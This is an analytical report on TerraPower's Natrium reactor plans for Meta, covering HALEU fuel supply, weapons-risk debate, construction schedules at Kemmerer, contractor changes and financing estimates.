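- Centrus makes 12 tonnes a year from the start of 2029, Urenco 10 tonnes a year from 2031 and ASP 15 tonnes a year from 2028. Every tonne goes to TerraPower.

The last assumption is far too generous, so the supply columns are upper limits. General Matter and the government's stock are left out because there are no figures for how much TerraPower might receive from them.

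| Needed by the end of | Units covered | HALEU needed | Centrus | Urenco | ASP Isotopes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2029 | Kemmerer | 15–20 t | 12 t | None | 30 t |
| 2030 | Kemmerer and Meta's first two | 45–60 t | 24 t | None | 45 t |
| 2033 | All nine, with early reloads | 160–205 t | 60 t | 30 t | 90 t |

If ASP is included, planned supply would cover the first three units and perhaps all nine. Without ASP, Centrus and Urenco together could supply only about half of what TerraPower needs by 2030 or 2033, even if they had no other customers. TerraPower could obtain the fuel for Kemmerer's first core if the government provides several tonnes. The fuel for Meta's first two units looks very hard to obtain in time for 2032, unless General Matter delivers early or Centrus expands faster than planned.

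The estimate could be too high. Lyman published his figures in 2021, and the advanced fuel that TerraPower hopes to license in the early 2030s should last longer, which could reduce the reloads. The reactors would still need large first cores.

### The dispute over weapons risk

Lyman also objects to HALEU itself. *The weapons potential of high-assay low-enriched uranium*, which he wrote with Scott Kemp, hydrogen bomb designer Richard Garwin and two others, argues that HALEU could be used in a bomb without further enrichment. The paper, published in *Science* in June 2024, estimates that a tonne or less of uranium enriched to 19.75% could produce an explosion on the scale of Hiroshima. It considers the 20% enrichment limit reasonable for the small amounts of HALEU used in research reactors, but not for the tonnes that power reactors will use. It proposes a limit of 10% to 12%, or security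 close to that for weapons material.

A second concern is that a country with a stock of HALEU and some centrifuges could quickly enrich it to weapons grade, because enriching natural uranium to 19.75% takes about nine-tenths of the work needed to reach that level.

Supporters of HALEU reply that the 20% limit has been part of international safeguards for decades. They also argue that a bomb made from HALEU would be heavy and hard to design, that a thief would have to remove hundreds of kilograms from a guarded site, and that a government seeking weapons would have better options.

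These replies are fairly convincing for reactors in the United States, which already has nuclear weapons and guards its plants. They are weaker for exports, and TerraPower wants to sell Natrium abroad. A country that bought one would have a legitimate reason to hold at least 15 times the amount in the *Science* estimate. For Meta, the main risk is a change in the rules. A 12% limit would probably force TerraPower to redesign the core and repeat much of its licensing work, though the government's 2026 awards suggest it doesn't plan to impose one.

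### Spent fuel

At 3.6 tonnes a year, one unit would discharge roughly 155 to 160 tonnes of spent fuel over a 40-year licence, including its last core. This is about half the weight that an ordinary reactor discharges for the same amount of electricity, but each tonne contains more radioactive waste because it has produced more energy.

The sodium inside the fuel rods makes disposal harder because it reacts with water. The Department of Energy has spent decades treating similar fuel from EBR-II in Idaho. The United States also has no permanent repository, so the spent fuel will probably stay at each plant for many years.

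### Contracts and deliveries that would show progress

The best evidence that Kemmerer will get its fuel would be a final contract with the Department of Energy or an enricher that specifies a tonnage and delivery dates. About 15 to 20 tonnes of HALEU would then have to reach the metal conversion plant by around the end of 2029. Before that, the NRC would have to license the Richland and Wilmington facilities to handle HALEU, and Framatome would have to make its first HALEU metal.

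The Meta units need their own fuel contracts, because Kemmerer's first core will not supply them. Another memorandum of understanding would not be enough. An order for the first two units would cover 30 to 40 tonnes, plus reloads, and would probably include prepayment. Antares, a developer of very small reactors, agreed to prepay Centrus in September 2026, and the money will help Centrus expand (World Nuclear News' *Antares, Centrus sign multi-year HALEU contract* (2026)). Meta's development money could fund a similar prepayment, though neither Meta nor TerraPower has mentioned one.

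If TerraPower has no such order by the end of 2027, an enricher would have about three years to add the capacity and produce the fuel, and meeting the 2032 date would be very unlikely. Earlier warning signs would appear if Centrus's 2029 expansion is delayed or the Pelindaba plant is still not under construction.

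## Building the first plant and the units for Meta

In early December 2026, TerraPower was building Kemmerer Unit 1 without a main contractor. Bechtel, an American engineering firm that had worked on the project since 2020, left in September, and TerraPower does not appear to have named a replacement. Meta's units will copy Kemmerer's design, so progress at Kemmerer is the best available guide to when Meta's units could be ready.

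### Kemmerer's schedule so far

The Department of Energy chose Natrium in 2020 for its Advanced Reactor Demonstration Program, which aimed to have reactors running within five to seven years, according to World Nuclear News' *Terrapower selects Bechtel as Natrium reactor partner*. That meant 2027 at the latest. TerraPower later planned for 2028 and then, after it lost its Russian fuel supply, for 2030. Its press releases still give 2030, but Power Magazine reports that the company has told the NRC it expects to finish by 28 February 2031. The plant is three to four years behind the original schedule, and all of that delay came before nuclear construction began. Large nuclear projects usually fall behind most during construction, so the hardest part of the schedule is still to come.

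TerraPower started in June 2024 with buildings that did not need an NRC permit. They include a training centre and the Sodium Test and Fill Facility, where the company will test equipment and handle sodium before the sodium goes into the plant. TerraPower (2026) dates the official start of construction on the plant itself to 23 April 2026. *TerraPower breaks ground on a rarity* (Koshmrl and Dorgan, 2026) reports that machines were shaping bare ground at the reactor site the day before. By September crews were excavating, and Bechtel said it had begun foundation work. Neither company appears to have announced the pouring of the first nuclear concrete, from which the industry normally counts construction time.

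Koshmrl and Dorgan give a construction time of 42 months and a finish in 2031. Counted from the official start in April 2026, 42 months would end in October 2029, so they most likely run from a later point, such as the first nuclear concrete. If so, TerraPower would have to pour that concrete between the end of February and the end of August 2027 to finish within its permit's dates, August 2030 to February 2031. Those dates are 52 to 58 months after the official start, which is close to the five years given in ENR's *Next-Gen $4B Nuclear Power Plant in Wyo. Gets Key Approvals*.

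### Making the parts

The largest parts of the reactor come from several countries. HD Hyundai, a South Korean shipbuilding group, is making the reactor vessel. Doosan Enerbility, also South Korean, is supplying the guard vessel, the core barrel and the internal supports. Equipos Nucleares in Spain is making the reactor's head, and Marmen, which has plants in Canada and the United States, is making the rotating plug in the head.

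In July 2025 TerraPower (2025) announced that it had secured all the items that take longest to make, but this seems not to have included a manufacturing contract for Doosan's parts. Doosan signed that contract only in August 2026, according to World Nuclear News' *Doosan Enerbility contracted for Natrium components* (2026), although Nuclear Engineering International had reported in April that Doosan was already producing the guard vessel. Doosan had spent the 20 months before the contract studying how to make the parts and improving their design.

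Some of the other equipment is at an earlier stage. On 31 August 2026 TerraPower (2026) announced 12 more supplier awards and described seven of them as design work. Those seven include awards for the control rod drives, a tank for storing fuel outside the reactor vessel and the lift that moves fuel. The other five are for equipment such as valves, flow meters and an air-cooled sodium heat exchanger.

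Levesque said in January that TerraPower had completed its design, and in April that about 1,000 engineers had worked on it for over three years. The January statement can be true even though the control rod drives are not fully designed, since suppliers often work out the details of a part after the plant's designers have fixed what it must do. But Vogtle, a two-reactor project in Georgia, was delayed by years partly because construction began before the detailed design was ready. If Kemmerer is to load fuel in 2030, TerraPower and its supplier have about four years to finish designing the drives, then test, make and install them.

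According to Nuclear Engineering International, loads up to 10 metres across and 15 metres tall will arrive at West Coast ports and continue to Wyoming by road or rail, some of them in sections. Workers will weld the vessels together in a fabrication building of about 6,100 square metres on the site, which should let them find parts that don't fit before moving them into the reactor building. TerraPower and Bechtel also built a detailed digital model of the plant to check that parts from different suppliers match.

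These precautions will catch parts that are the wrong shape, but they can't make up for missing paperwork. If a manufacturer misses a required quality check, the buyer or the NRC may reject a part even if it has no visible defects. TerraPower has one supplier for each of the main reactor parts, so replacing a rejected vessel could take years.

### Bechtel's departure

In its 2020 grant application, TerraPower named Bechtel as the partner that would help design, license and build the plant. Bechtel calls itself the only contractor to have brought 21st-century nuclear plants into service in the United States, referring to its work at Vogtle. In April 2026 the head of its nuclear business promised "execution certainty" at Kemmerer, but five months later Bechtel was leaving the project.

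The news came out through a layoff notice that Bechtel filed with the state of Virginia, which Thibault (2026) reported on 18 September in *Bechtel splits with Bill Gates-backed nuclear project, files layoff notice*. According to Thibault, Bechtel wrote in the notice that the two companies could not agree on how to move to the next phase. The notice covered about 200 positions, though a spokeswoman later said that Bechtel expected to move the staff to other projects without layoffs.

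Both companies had called Bechtel the engineering, procurement and construction (EPC) contractor. But the spokeswoman told World Nuclear News that Bechtel had worked under an earlier phase of the contract, "prior to full EPC scope", so it seems never to have had a firm contract to build the whole plant. Its work included support for the permit application, major equipment orders and the outer shell of the Sodium Test and Fill Facility, which it is staying to complete.

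Neither company has explained the disagreement. I would normally guess that it was over price, but here the sharing of risk seems at least as likely.

A month earlier, TerraPower had announced that another builder would guarantee the price and completion date of its later reactors. An experienced contractor would have good reason to refuse such a guarantee for the first plant of its kind, especially while suppliers were still designing parts of it. Bechtel had seen the danger at Vogtle, where it took over construction in 2017 after the reactor's designer, Westinghouse, went bankrupt under fixed-price contracts. Bechtel's own contract there reimbursed its costs and added a fee.

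TerraPower said it would rebid the EPC contract and keep to the current schedule, using the subcontractors already on site and "commercial-grade firms" for support. This is plausible for excavation and the energy island, which ordinary industrial contractors can build. It is less plausible for the reactor building, where someone has to coordinate the trades, the deliveries and the quality records that the NRC will inspect. TerraPower, which has never built a power plant, will have to do that itself until a new contractor arrives. But if first nuclear concrete is not due until 2027, the company has some months to hire one before the vacancy delays the plant.

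The gap has already affected Kemmerer. Bechtel was considering about seven proposals to house construction workers when it left, according to *Kemmerer Plans For 1,600 Nuclear Plant Workers In Limbo* (Meadows, 2026). The mayor understood that Bechtel would pass the proposals to its successor, but could not confirm this. In October the city extended until 8 December one bidder's option to lease more than 70 acres.

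The city planner expects a quarter of the workforce, about 400 people at the peak, to live in recreational vehicles, and said that 83 new hookups were nearly ready. A data centre to the south and a helium plant to the north may compete for the same housing and workers. These problems would not be hard to solve with a contractor in place, but housing companies are unlikely to build until they know who will hire the workers and when.

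### The Hyundai agreement

On 14 August 2026 TerraPower announced that it had "selected" Hyundai Engineering & Construction (Hyundai E&C) as the engineering, procurement and construction contractor for up to eight future reactors. Hyundai E&C belongs to Hyundai Motor Group and is separate from HD Hyundai, which makes the reactor vessel. TerraPower said the work would come with completion, price and performance guarantees, intended to make commercial loans easier to get.

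Each guarantee would move a different risk from the plant's owner to the builder:

- **Completion.** The builder promises to finish by a set date and usually pays for each day of delay, up to a limit. At an invented price of $100 per MWh, a dual-unit plant at full output would earn about $1.66 million a day, so a year's delay would cost the owner roughly $600 million in sales.
- **Price.** The builder accepts a fixed price or a ceiling. If it agreed to build a plant for $3 billion (again an invented figure) and spent $4 billion, it would lose the extra billion. Builders charge more for taking this risk.
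- **Performance.** The finished plant has to pass tests of output and efficiency, or the builder pays compensation. If a reactor produced 336 MW instead of a guaranteed 345 MW, the owner would lose about $7 million a year at $100 per MWh and 90% of full output.

Such guarantees normally exclude changes that the owner or the regulator demands. This could matter a lot for Natrium, because the NRC has not approved the final design. A builder would also hesitate to guarantee the output of a reactor that another company designed, so TerraPower might have to guarantee that itself.

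A guarantee also depends on the company's ability to honor it. Westinghouse had agreed to fixed prices for VC Summer, a two-reactor project in South Carolina, but the owners abandoned the project in 2017 after Westinghouse went bankrupt. They recovered some money from Westinghouse's parent, Toshiba.

Hyundai Motor Group's *Hyundai E&C to Lead the Era of Next-Generation Nuclear Power Commercialization* describes the agreement more cautiously. It calls Hyundai E&C the "preferred EPC partner", with a right to serve as EPC partner on up to eight later units, and does not mention guarantees. The two accounts are compatible if the framework sets out terms for later contracts, as frameworks usually do. Hyundai is very unlikely to have already guaranteed the price of plants that have no sites, so TerraPower probably expects to get the guarantees when it signs a contract for each plant.

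Neither company identifies the eight units as Meta's. Hyundai names Meta only as a customer of TerraPower, and TerraPower mentions Meta only in its background paragraph, which now gives 2035 as the date for Meta's eight plants.

Hyundai E&C has built 24 large reactors, none cooled by sodium. It could also bid for the vacant contract at Kemmerer, although neither company has said it will. Winning that contract would give it experience with a sodium-cooled reactor before it had to make any guarantees for the later units.

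### The application date for 2032

Kemmerer's timeline gives a rough deadline for the first permit application for Meta's units. TerraPower started construction at Kemmerer 25 months after applying for its permit, and the permit's completion dates imply a build of 52 to 58 months. The table counts back from 31 December 2032. All dates are month-ends.

| Assumption | Application to construction start | Construction | Start by | Apply by |
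|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kemmerer's pace, latest completion date | 25 months | 58 months | February 2028 | January 2026 |
| Kemmerer's pace, earliest completion date | 25 months | 52 months | August 2028 | July 2026 |
| Faster review | 18 months | 52 months | August 2028 | February 2027 |
| Faster review and construction | 18 months | 42 months | June 2029 | December 2027 |

For power at the beginning of 2032, every deadline would be a year earlier.

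At Kemmerer's pace, TerraPower has already missed the deadline to apply, since it does not appear to have done so. With an 18-month review, the limit under the new federal rules, it would have to apply within three months, and it has not publicly named a site. Only the schedule in the last row leaves a realistic amount of time to prepare an application, and it assumes that TerraPower can build the plant within 42 months of the official start.

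Even that may not be enough. Suppose TerraPower names a site in January 2027. If it needs only a year to prepare its application, followed by an 18-month review and 42 months of construction, the plant would be ready in January 2033. If every stage took as long as at Kemmerer, including the 28 months between choosing the site and applying, it would be ready between October 2035 and April 2036. In a middle case, with 18 months of preparation, 18 months of review and 52 months of construction, it would be ready in May 2034.

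TerraPower could save some time by starting early on the energy island, as it did at Kemmerer, or by having already studied a site privately. Building two reactors on the site could add time, because builders often start the second some months after the first so that crews can move from one to the other. The two could easily be finished in different calendar years. So 2032 still looks possible for one reactor if almost everything goes right, but 2034 is more reasonable to expect.

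TerraPower has more time to build the six further units, but they also involve more work. With an 18-month review and 52 months of construction, it would have to apply for all six by February 2030 to finish by the end of 2035. If it built them in pairs, it would need three sites and three applications before Kemmerer had produced any power.

### How long other reactors have taken

The 52-month figure is itself a plan that TerraPower has yet to carry out. These are approximate times from first nuclear concrete to commercial operation for some recent water-cooled reactors:

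| Reactor | Country | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Tianwan 5 | China | 4.7 years |
| Shin Kori 1 | South Korea | 4.7 years |
| Zhangzhou 1 | China | 5.2 years |
| Barakah 1 to 4 | United Arab Emirates | 8.4 to 9.1 years |
| Sanmen 1 | China | 9.4 years |
| Shin Hanul 1 | South Korea | 10.4 years |
| Vogtle 3 | United States | 10.4 years |

China and South Korea built reactors fastest when they used designs they had built before, with suppliers and crews that had recently finished similar plants. Sanmen 1 was the first reactor of the Westinghouse design also used at Vogtle, and it took almost as long to build as Vogtle 3 despite China's experience. This suggests that much of Vogtle's delay, about seven years against the original plan, came from building a new design.

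Korea's construction times have varied more than its reputation suggests. Shin Hanul 1 took more than twice as long to build as Shin Kori 1, partly because of extra safety reviews and a scandal over forged quality certificates. Korean companies, including Hyundai E&C, also built Barakah, where the later units took about as long as the first even though all four used the same design. Repetition evidently helps less when the operator or regulator is new to the work.

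Natrium should be quicker to build than these reactors because it produces about a third as much electricity as one of Vogtle's, runs at low pressure, and ordinary contractors can build much of the plant. But TerraPower's schedule of 52 months, or 4.3 years, is shorter than the construction time of any reactor in the table, even though TerraPower counts from excavation, which comes before first concrete. The closest recent sodium-cooled project, a 500 MW reactor in India, is a discouraging precedent. India began building it in 2004 and planned to finish around 2010, but did not begin loading its core until 2024.

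To meet the 2032 date with a 52-month build, TerraPower would have to start Meta's units by August 2028, two years before Kemmerer's earliest completion date. By then, its builders could have learned from Kemmerer's excavation and concrete work, but not from filling the plant with sodium or starting it up, the stages where a first sodium plant is likely to have its most unusual problems.

### Reactor vessels and competing orders

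HD Hyundai aims to supply two to three reactor vessels a year, according to the Korean-language news report *HD현대, 테라파워·현대건설과 SMR 상용화 속도…美 시장 정조준* (이, 2026). It does not yet have that capacity and plans to invest in it before the reactors reach the market. World Nuclear News' *TerraPower and HD Hyundai sign Natrium reactor agreements* describes HD Hyundai's shipbuilding subsidiary as the preferred manufacturer for the vessel and the parts around it.

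Meta is not the only possible customer for those vessels:

| Customer or country | Units after Kemmerer | Target date | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Up to 8 | 2032 and 2035 | Development funding and energy rights |
| PacifiCorp, a western US utility | Up to 5 | 2035 | A joint study that began in 2022 |
| Britain | At least 1 | 2034 | TerraPower's target |
| South Korea | At least 1 | None given | A term sheet with SK Innovation |

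The British date comes from Twidale (2026), *Gates-backed TerraPower targets British nuclear power plant start by 2034*. Nuclear Engineering International (NEI Magazine) counts "commitments and commercial partnerships" for up to 14 plants, which seems to be Kemmerer plus the first two rows of the table. That total includes five plants in a feasibility study and six that Meta may never use, so "commitments" is too strong a word for it.

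If each vessel has to reach its site two years before the plant starts, and every customer wants power by the end of 2035, HD Hyundai would have to deliver all the vessels by the end of 2033. It would need to make at least two a year from the start of 2030 to supply Meta's eight units alone, or three a year from the start of 2029 to supply all 15. Vessel production should therefore not delay Meta's reactors unless HD Hyundai expands late or other customers order first. TerraPower also needs enough heads, guard vessels, pumps and heat exchangers, and their makers do not appear to have published similar targets.

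The timing of the orders matters more than the annual rate. HD Hyundai won the order for Kemmerer's vessel in December 2024, 68 months before the plant's earliest completion date. At the same interval, TerraPower would have to order the vessels for Meta's first two reactors by April 2027 to finish the reactors by the end of 2032. Repeat orders should be quicker because the manufacturer will already know how to make the part. But a factory owner is unlikely to pay for new equipment based only on studies and rights, so the first customer to place a firm order may have its parts made first.

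Levesque told Koshmrl and Dorgan that TerraPower planned to deliver 10 to 12 units a year by the end of the 2030s, at least three times HD Hyundai's upper target. That would require several more factories, and the plan is little help in judging Meta's chances in 2032.

### Signs of slippage

The following dates come from the calculations above, apart from the operating licence target, which Nuclear Engineering International reported in April 2026.

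| By the end of | Event to look for | If it has not happened |
|---|---|---|
| February 2027 | Permit application for Meta's first two units | 2032 requires construction faster than Kemmerer's plan |
| April 2027 | Vessel orders for those units | HD Hyundai must work faster than it did for Kemmerer |
| August 2027 | First nuclear concrete at Kemmerer | A 42-month build would run past the permit's latest completion date |
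| December 2027 | Operating licence application for Kemmerer | TerraPower has missed its own target, probably because the final design is late |
| December 2027 | Permit application for Meta's first two units, if still missing | 2032 is out of reach even with an 18-month review and a 42-month build |
| February 2030 | Applications for the six further units | 2035 requires construction faster than Kemmerer's plan |

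TerraPower should sign a new EPC contract for Kemmerer before the first nuclear concrete is poured, and the contract's terms will be as informative as its date. If an experienced builder accepts a fixed price and a completion date, that will be good evidence that the schedule is realistic, because the builder would lose money if the work ran late. A contract that reimburses the builder's costs would let work start sooner but leave TerraPower and its backers to pay for delays. If TerraPower still has no contractor by mid-2027, its assurance that the schedule is unchanged will be hard to believe.

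## Paying for the reactors and what Meta's money does

TerraPower has announced about $1.5 billion of new equity (money investors provide in return for part-ownership) since 2022, which is less than its $2 billion share of Kemmerer Unit 1. Based on available estimates, Meta's first two reactors would cost roughly $5 billion to $8 billion, and all eight $20 billion to $32 billion. Nobody has publicly committed to provide most of that money.

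### TerraPower's investors

Gates led a $750 million fundraising in 2022 and was still the biggest investor a year later, according to City AM's *Bill Gates-backed nuclear contender Terra Power aims to build dozens of UK*. SK Group, a South Korean conglomerate, invested $250 million through two of its companies and became the second-largest shareholder (World Nuclear News, *KHNP takes stake in TerraPower*). TerraPower raised a total of $830 million in 2022 (TerraPower, 2023).

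In June 2025 TerraPower raised another $650 million from investors including Gates, HD Hyundai and, for the first time, Nvidia's venture arm. The company said the money would support both the first plant and later ones (TerraPower, 2025). HD Hyundai is making Kemmerer's reactor vessel and hopes to make many more, and Nvidia sells chips to companies that are short of electricity. Both would gain from a fleet of Natrium plants even if their TerraPower shares did poorly, so they may be more patient than an ordinary fund.

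Korea Hydro & Nuclear Power (KHNP), South Korea's state-owned nuclear operator, became a TerraPower shareholder in January 2026. TerraPower (2026) announced the investment 11 days after the Meta agreement, but it was probably not a response to the deal, because the US government had finished its security review of the investment in December. KHNP bought part of SK's existing stake, so the purchase probably brought TerraPower no new cash. Nuclear Engineering International reported that SK said it was still the second-largest shareholder after the sale.

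TerraPower has announced two rounds totaling $1.48 billion and does not appear to have announced another by early December 2026. The true total is higher, because Gates had been funding the company for years before 2022 and a private company can raise money without announcing it. Still, TerraPower has to pay for Kemmerer, its staff and its work on later plants from this money, and it will almost certainly need more.

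### The federal share of Kemmerer Unit 1

Shenk (2026), in *US cost-sharing thrusts next-gen nuclear into construction phase*, puts Kemmerer's cost at about $4 billion. The Department of Energy pays up to about $2 billion of this through the ARDP, and TerraPower and its investors match each federal dollar. The first federal instalment was $80 million, in 2020. According to Shenk, developers in the program receive fixed payments for completing agreed milestones. TerraPower therefore has to fund each stage before the government pays its share, and a delay at the site could also delay the next payment.

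The award covers only Kemmerer. Meta's units will benefit indirectly, because the program is helping to pay for a design, safety analysis and fuel facilities that they can also use, but it will not pay for their concrete, reactor vessels or turbines.

Because the federal share has a ceiling, TerraPower's share can grow beyond half. If Kemmerer ended up costing $5 billion and the ceiling stayed at $2 billion, TerraPower would pay $3 billion. The original $4 billion estimate may already be out of date. The news site WyoFile reported in its account of the April 2026 groundbreaking that the price had risen. Levesque said that the cost of labour and steel had "changed a lot", but declined to give a new figure.

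The government may agree to raise its funding ceiling. In August 2026 X-energy, the other main developer in the program, said it would get an extra $1 billion for its Long Mott project on the same matching terms. This would bring its federal funding to about $2.15 billion, according to Nuclear News' *X-energy, TerraPower share updates on advanced reactor projects* (2026). TerraPower has announced no such increase. If it got one, it would have to match the extra money, which would leave less for Meta's plants.

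### What the Meta units might cost

Kemmerer's $4 billion works out to about $11,600 per kilowatt (kW) of steady output. The research company BloombergNEF estimated that 690 MW from TerraPower and 1.2 GW from Oklo would cost more than $14 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Deals Need $14 Billion in New Reactors, BloombergNEF Says* (2026). That averages about $7,400 per kW, 36% less than Kemmerer. If Oklo's much smaller reactors cost more per kW than TerraPower's, the estimate implies an even lower figure for TerraPower.

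Meta's units should cost less than Kemmerer, because Kemmerer's budget includes work that TerraPower will not have to repeat in full. That work includes designing and licensing the reactor, developing new analysis methods, building the sodium test facility, and developing the fuel and a plant to make it (Creamer Media, 2026). If a quarter of the $4 billion were one-off spending (a share assumed for illustration), a second reactor would cost $3 billion, or about $8,700 per kW. To reach $7,400 per kW, builders would also have to work faster or suppliers would have to charge less.

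This estimate of capital cost per MWh assumes that the owner borrows the full construction cost and repays the loan in equal yearly amounts. For a cost C, an interest rate r and a term of n years, the yearly payment is C × r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n). At 8% over 30 years, the payment is 8.88% of the construction cost, or about $355 million a year for Kemmerer's owner. At 90% of full output, the plant would produce 2.72 million MWh a year, so capital alone would cost about $131 per MWh. At BloombergNEF's average, it would cost $83 per MWh.

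| | At Kemmerer's cost | At BloombergNEF's average |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per kW | $11,600 | $7,400 |
| Two reactors | $8.0 billion | $5.1 billion |
| Eight reactors | $32 billion | $20.4 billion |
| Capital per MWh, 5% over 30 years | $96 | $61 |
| Capital per MWh, 8% over 30 years | $131 | $83 |
| Capital per MWh, 11% over 30 years | $169 | $108 |
| Capital per MWh, 8% over 20 years | $150 | $96 |

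The interest rate matters about as much as the construction cost. A reactor built at Kemmerer's price and financed at 5% would be cheaper than one built at BloombergNEF's price and financed at 11%. The last row matters because Meta's PPAs with Vistra and Constellation run for 20 years, and lenders usually want to be repaid before the contract ends.

These figures leave out several costs:

- **Interest during construction.** If TerraPower spent the money evenly over 52 months at 8%, and neither estimate already includes interest, the cost of capital would rise by about 19%. The $131 would become $155, and the $83 would become $99.
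- **Staff.** Kemmerer will need about 250 people. At an assumed $200,000 each, they would add $18 per MWh.
- **Fuel.** HALEU has no established market price. At an assumed $20,000 per kilogram, the 3.6 tonnes a year that Lyman estimates would add about $26, before the cost of turning it into fuel rods.
- **Grid connection.** Kemmerer will use spare capacity in the connection of the neighbouring Naughton power plant. Meta's units may need new lines.
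- **Outages.** If a reactor ran at 70% of full output instead of 90%, the $131 would become $168, and the $83 would become $107.

The first three alone add up to about $144 to $200 per MWh before any tax credits. The investment bank Lazard publishes a similar range of $141 to $220 for new US nuclear power, which *Direct Testimony of David Williams* (Williams, 2026) cites in evidence to Utah's utility regulator. The match is partly luck, since Lazard's figures come from estimates for Vogtle. Williams also cites the US Energy Information Administration's figure of $81.45 for advanced nuclear plants starting up in 2030, but that figure includes tax credits.

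PPA prices are lower than the $144 to $200 range. In 2025, developers were offering new wind and solar power at very roughly $55 to $75 per MWh. Nuclear contracts are usually secret, but analysts at Jefferies, another investment bank, estimated in 2024 that Microsoft would pay about $110 to $115 for power from the restarted Three Mile Island reactor. The Kemmerer PPA would be the best comparison, but its price is blacked out in the public copy of Williams's testimony.

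Levesque has given one price himself, saying that Natrium plants in Britain would produce power for less than £100 ($135) per MWh, according to a September 2026 article carried by Euronext. Staff and fuel would take about $45 of that, leaving $90 for capital. At 8% over 30 years, that would pay for a reactor costing about $8,000 per kW. If the owner also had to cover interest during construction, the reactor could cost no more than about $6,700 per kW, or 42% less than Kemmerer. Unless the plants get large subsidies or very cheap loans, Levesque's price depends on a steep fall in cost.

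Meta could afford to pay well above the market price. An extra $30 per MWh for the full output of two reactors would cost about $163 million a year, which is trivial next to the $349 billion of commitments in its second-quarter accounts. But it may not choose to pay more, especially if gas plants or solar farms with batteries can serve the same data centres sooner and for less.

### What Meta's commitment does at each stage

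A developer usually pays for a power plant in four stages, and the money comes from different people at each.

| Stage | What the money pays for | Who usually provides it | Meta's part so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development | Site studies, the permit application and early deposits | The developer, sometimes a customer | Funding for two units |
| Equity | Part of construction, with the first losses if costs rise | The plant's owners | None announced |
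| Construction debt | Most of construction | Banks and governments | None announced |
| Revenue | Running costs, loan repayments and profit | Buyers of the electricity | Rights to energy from six units, but no announced PPA |

Meta says its nuclear agreements help developers raise capital. This claim is most convincing at the development stage, because banks rarely lend for site studies and permit applications, which leave them nothing to sell if the project fails. If this work cost 3% of a $5.1 billion plant (another invented share), the bill would be about $150 million, or a tenth of the equity that TerraPower announced in 2022 and 2025. Meta's money frees an equal amount of TerraPower's own funds for the Kemmerer plant.

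The equity stage is harder to judge. An investor would probably value TerraPower more highly with Meta as a customer, but the company's last announced round closed seven months before the deal, and nobody has announced another in the eleven months since. There is better evidence that federal money attracted private investors. Adam Stein of the Breakthrough Institute told Shenk that the private half of the ARDP projects' funding probably would not have existed without the public half.

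Meta could help most with debt, but development funding and energy rights are not enough to secure a loan. Suppose the two-reactor plant costs $5.1 billion and its owner borrows 70% of that at 7% over 20 years. Loan payments would be about $338 million a year, and running costs, at $45 per MWh, would be about $245 million. The plant would have to sell its power for at least $107 per MWh to cover both. At $135 per MWh, it would have $490 million a year left after running costs, or 1.45 times the loan payments, which a bank might accept. At $60, it would have only $82 million left and would default.

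A bank that expects prices nearer $60 will therefore want a signed PPA at a higher price from a highly creditworthy buyer such as Meta. If Meta's PPA lowered the average cost of capital from 11% to 8%, the plant would save about $134 million a year, so the PPA could soon be worth more to TerraPower than the development money.

Energy rights give a lender much less to rely on, because Meta may never use them. They could even delay sales to other buyers. If Meta holds an option on a unit's output, TerraPower can't promise that output to anyone else until Meta declines it. Shenk writes that TerraPower, Kairos and X-energy have all signed contracts to sell their output, and describes TerraPower's deal with Meta in that context. TerraPower has such a contract for Kemmerer, but probably not for Meta's units.

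Kemmerer's financing shows that a developer can start building before its sales contract is final. In October 2025, PacifiCorp's subsidiary Rocky Mountain Power asked Utah to approve a power purchase agreement for the plant. The Utah Public Service Commission (2026) approved it on 1 June 2026, more than a month after construction began. The contract lasts 40 years, and King & Spalding (2026), a law firm, describes it as a source of financial stability for TerraPower. TerraPower could start early because federal grants and its own investors were paying. To do the same for Meta's first two reactors without any federal cost share, it would need at least three times as much equity as it has announced since 2022.

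TerraPower seems to expect to borrow for its later plants, since it wants Hyundai's construction guarantees to make loans easier to get. A lender will probably also want a power purchase agreement, a permit and a fuel contract.

### Federal loans, tax credits and Korean export finance

The Department of Energy can lend or guarantee up to 80% of an energy project's cost, often at close to the government's own borrowing rate. It supported Vogtle with about $12 billion. If a federal loan cut the average cost of capital from 8% to 5%, Meta's first two reactors would save about $22 per MWh, or $120 million a year, at BloombergNEF's average. By law, the department must find a reasonable prospect of repayment, so a PPA would also help secure a loan. TerraPower does not appear to have announced a federal loan for these units.

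**Tax credits.** The owner of a new reactor can normally claim a tax credit worth 30% of its investment if the builders meet rules on wages. This would cut the capital cost from $83 to about $58 per MWh, or from $131 to $91. The owner can instead choose a credit of about $30 for each MWh produced in the first ten years. Spread over 30 years at 8%, this credit is worth only about $18 per MWh, so the investment credit looks better for an expensive plant. Under the tax law of July 2025, reactors that start construction by the end of 2033 can still get the full credit. Meta's units should meet that deadline even if they are a few years late.

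The investment credit would probably be the largest public contribution to Meta's reactors. It would be worth $1.5 billion to $2.4 billion for the first two. But most of it arrives when the plant enters service, so the owner still has to finance construction, perhaps by borrowing against the credit.

The Export-Import Bank of Korea said in August 2026 that it planned to offer loans and guarantees for projects by TerraPower and Korean companies, and to work with its American counterpart, World Nuclear News reported. TXF's *Kexim eyes TerraPower SMR financing* (2026) says only that the bank is "considering" this, which seems more accurate because the bank hasn't named a sum or a plant. Such banks lend to help their own country's companies win orders. With HD Hyundai making the vessels and Hyundai E&C building the plants, Korean companies could receive a large share of the spending on Meta's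 units, so the bank has a good reason to lend.

### Who pays for overruns or a cancelled plant

At Kemmerer, TerraPower's investors would pay any costs above the federal ceiling. Levesque promised that customers in Wyoming and Utah would pay "zero of that first-of-a-kind investment", according to Cowboy State Daily's *Full Speed Ahead* (2026). Williams, who works for the state agency that represents the public interest in utility cases, found that the PPA protects customers from construction overruns.

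Williams was less satisfied about the price. Levesque said customers would pay the market price, but in January Williams wrote that Rocky Mountain Power had not compared the contract with other sources of power under different gas and carbon prices. He recommended approval only if the utility did so. His agency, the state's consumer advocate and an environmental group later signed a settlement with the utility, and the commission approved it. Utah's customers will not pay extra if construction goes over budget, but they could still pay too much if other power turns out cheaper over the next 40 years.

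Who would pay for cost overruns on Meta's units depends on contracts that the companies have not published or not yet written. Normally the builder would absorb overruns up to the limits of its guarantees, then the owners would put in more equity, and the lenders would lose money if the owners abandoned the project. Meta would pay only if its purchase price rose with the construction cost, or if it had agreed to cover part of the overrun directly.

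The owners would have little margin for cost overruns. If they put up 30% of a $5.1 billion plant, or about $1.5 billion, a 30% overrun would force them to double their investment. Vogtle's cost rose from $14 billion to over $30 billion. A similar increase would take the two-reactor plant to about $11 billion, and owners with $1.5 billion of equity could not cover the difference.

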